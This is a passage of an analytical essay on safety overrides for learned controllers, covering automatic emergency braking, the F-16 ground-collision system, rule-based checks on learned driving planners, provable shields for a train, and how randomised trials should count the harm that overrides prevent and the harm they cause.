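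High speeds make the override's decision harder. With braking of 9 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and 43 metres from 62 miles per hour. At the higher speed, the system has to decide whether to brake while the obstacle is still far away and its sensors provide less detail. A mistaken stop is also more dangerous at high speed.

The Department of Transportation's rulemaking includes two tests for false triggers. In the steel trench plate test, the car drives over a metal plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the pass-through test, it drives between two parked cars. These are sensible checks for known faults, but they can't show how often a system brakes for shadows, bridges or bends.

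On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and its risks. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

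*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The delay would do less harm than the crash studies might suggest, because almost all new cars already have AEB and the delay would only postpone the improvement from today's systems to the stricter standard. Nobody can say how large the net improvement would be without knowing how many false stops the stricter standard would add.

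### The F-16's ground-collision system

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s had 34 accidents in which a pilot flew a working aircraft into the ground, and 24 people died (DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012)). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the override that saved the student pilot over Arizona in 2016. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*).

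Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves since the system entered service in late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In two of the incidents that Popular Science describes, the pilot had blacked out under high g-forces, and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

The engineers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply as part of their job. They would probably switch off an override that kept interrupting them, and then it could not prevent any collisions.

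Auto GCAS meets the second requirement by waiting until it is almost too late for its own manoeuvre to work. A pilot who is awake and can see the ground will nearly always have pulled up by then. If the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Waiting prevents most false triggers but leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position. Pilots can also overrule the system, as Defence Blog notes.

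The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to this kind of crash and says the system can prevent 98% of them. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is an estimate of the system's potential, and measuring the actual reduction would require the number of equipped jets that still hit the ground and the hours they flew. Even so, the saves of unconscious pilots are unusually strong evidence, because it's hard to see how those pilots would have survived otherwise.

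AEB and Auto GCAS both overrule humans, so they are evidence about learned controllers only by analogy. The analogy is weakest in two places. First, a distracted driver or an unconscious pilot fails for reasons that don't affect a radar or a terrain map, while a learned controller may use the same sensors as the override. Second, the F-16 pilots woke up, understood what had happened and helped, while a neural network that gets control back in an unfamiliar position may repeat the action that caused the trouble.

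### Learned controllers with an override above them

Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their override with a human pilot. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the controllers flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Some were practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controller off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

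These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter within limits and under human supervision. They provide little evidence about net risk, because there were few of them and nobody flew the agents unsupervised for comparison. A dogfight without a takeover also provides no evidence about how an agent behaves after a takeover.

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Matt Vitelli and colleagues trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based layer that checked each planned path for collisions and physical feasibility. If a path failed either check, the layer substituted a simpler one. The layer reduced the planner's collisions by 95%, and the combined system drove a real car through downtown San Francisco.

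If that reduction held on real roads, false triggers would have to be very harmful to cancel it. But the 95% figure comes from simulation, where the cars behind may not react to a sudden stop as people do. The planner is also old by 2026 standards, and a better one would have fewer collisions for the rules to prevent, as in the last row of the invented table.

In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), Yinan Zheng and colleagues tested a newer planner with and without a step that generates shifted versions of the planned path and picks the one that scores best under hand-written rules. The step raised the planner's score on nuPlan, a simulated driving benchmark scored out of 100, from about 83 to about 93 when the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, and from about 90 to 94 when the traffic replayed recorded movements.

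The larger gain came in the more realistic setting, which is encouraging. But the rules that choose the path reward much the same things as the benchmark, such as progress and avoiding collisions, so part of the gain may come from optimising for the test. The score also combines safety with comfort and progress, so a ten-point gain can't be converted into a number of injuries prevented.

Manufacturers are adopting similar designs. In January 2026, Nvidia described a driving system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned model drives while a separate, conventionally programmed safety stack runs in parallel. The separation could make the check more independent, but measuring how much it helps would require crash data.

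The evidence from driving favours a rule-based check in simulation, but it doesn't establish a net benefit for learned planners on public roads.

### Conditions that favour an override

Each term in the sum depends on something engineers can control. Rare triggers keep F low. Accurate sensing lowers F and raises c. A reachable safe state reduces both R and K, because the machine has somewhere harmless to go whether or not the danger was real. Testing the policy and override together can show whether reliance has raised n and whether the policy copes when it regains control.

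An override with accurate sensing lowers risk much more if that sensing is independent of the learned controller. Suppose the driving software misses one hazard in 10,000 and the override misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, one hazard in a million gets past both. But if half of the software's misses happen because a camera is blinded, and the override uses the same camera, the override misses those hazards too. About one hazard in 20,000 then gets past both, 50 times as many, although neither component has become less accurate on average.

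Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, identify a danger in systems where one learned model both chooses actions and evaluates them. Because the two parts share data and internal representations, one fault can defeat both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. For example, if the model loses track of an obstacle behind a parked van, it may plan a path through that space and also rate the path as clear.

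A safe state within reach can sometimes be proved in advance. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. A learned controller may drive as it likes, but the override allows it to accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate, and T the longest time between checks. The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated until the next check and then braked. If that point lies beyond e, the override brakes now. If A, B and T are correct, the train can always stop in time, whatever the controller proposes.

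The proof doesn't prevent false triggers. At 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the train may accelerate until it is 230 metres from the limit. If the track might slope downhill, the override has to allow for weaker braking and stronger acceleration. A slope that changes both by 0.5 metres per second squared roughly doubles the distance, to 462 metres. On level track, the override would then brake more than 200 metres too early.

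Feng and colleagues reduce this caution by updating the override as the train moves. The override starts with the worst slope that the engineers consider possible and tightens its estimate with each measurement. They require that new information never turns a state the override had treated as safe into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability. The method suits machines whose surroundings obey a simple equation better than machines on a city street.

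The table matches the main cases to the condition that failed most clearly.

| Case | What went wrong | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | The Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove | Independent sensing |
| Cruise dragging | The collision detector relied on the driving software's inaccurate track | Independent sensing |
| Zoox in San Francisco | The car braked for a wrongly predicted collision as a motorcycle approached from behind | Accurate sensing |
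| Pony.ai | A diagnostic check shut down the driving system of a moving car | Safe state within reach |
| Blocked database migration | The agent could neither finish the job nor undo it | Safe state within reach |
| Waymo power cut | Requests for help came faster than staff could answer | Testing of the combined system |
| Robot arm with a sponge | Corrections moved the arm to places its training had not covered | Testing of the combined system |
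| Fable 5 at launch | The classifier sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model | Rare triggers |

The migration is an invented example, and Zoox's braking may not have come from a fixed override. Several cases also belong in more than one row. For example, stopping was not a safe state for Zoox's car because the threat came from behind.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Auto GCAS triggers rarely because it waits, but waiting leaves less time to reach safety. A second set of sensors improves independence, but it can interfere with the first, as Uber's radar could with Volvo's. Testing also doesn't end when a system enters service. Air Force Reserve Command describes a test squadron that still tries out fixes for Auto GCAS problems that pilots find in the field.

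### What a fair trial must measure

Incident reports usually include the injuries an override causes but not the ones it prevents. Suppose two overrides each cause five injuries a year through false triggers, but the first prevents 50 a year and the second prevents one. Their incident reports could look identical, because a prevented injury leaves nothing to report. A list of prevented injuries omits the people the override hurt or failed to protect. Neither list gives the distance driven or the hours flown, which are needed to calculate an injury rate.

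A fair trial would compare total harm with and without the override under the same conditions. It doesn't have to classify every trigger as true or false. If researchers assign the override to vehicles at random and count every injury, the total includes all three terms. The count must include harm to people outside the vehicle, such as a motorcyclist behind it, and harm after the handback.

Random assignment matters because cars with an override often differ from those without one in other ways. PARTS had to adjust its estimates for cars from 2020 onwards because newer cars have fewer crashes anyway and almost all of them had AEB. If withholding an override seems unethical, a company can install it on its vehicles in random order over several months and compare those that have it with those that don't yet.

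Such a trial needs a great deal of driving. Suppose an override cuts serious crashes from 2 to 1.2 per million kilometres. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would have to drive about 39 million kilometres:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 + 1.2) / (2 − 1.2)² ≈ 39

A large robotaxi fleet could manage this, but a company testing a few prototypes would have to rely partly on simulation. There it can run each situation twice from the same starting point, once with the override and once without. Comparing the two runs shows which crashes the override prevented and which it caused, a breakdown that the robot-arm experiments lacked.

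Simulation has to be independent of the policy too. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator is useful for testing a policy only if it doesn't share the policy's weaknesses. If both were trained on recordings with few motorcycles, the simulator may never generate the motorcycle that the policy would miss. They also distinguish evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about what happens in operation, and an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a safe stop.

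Researchers can count how often an override would trigger on real roads with a shadow deployment, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used for their classifiers. Reviewers can then judge from the recordings which triggers were false, but not how much harm a false stop would do or how the policy would act after one.

A trial to detect reliance needs four groups in simulation: policies trained with the override and policies trained without it, each tested with the override on and off. If the policies trained with the override propose dangerous actions more often than those trained without it, the override has raised n. Testing only the finished system with the override on would measure total risk, but not what might happen if the override failed. Human drivers may take months to become complacent, so a trial that includes them has to last long enough for their habits to change.

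Finally, a trial that claims false triggers are rare should report how many kilometres were driven. If a fleet drives N kilometres without a false trigger, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/N per kilometre. Showing that an override brakes falsely less than once per 100,000 kilometres therefore takes about 300,000 kilometres without a false trigger. The hypothetical override in the basic case brakes falsely once per 2,000 kilometres, so it could pass a short track test without a false trigger.
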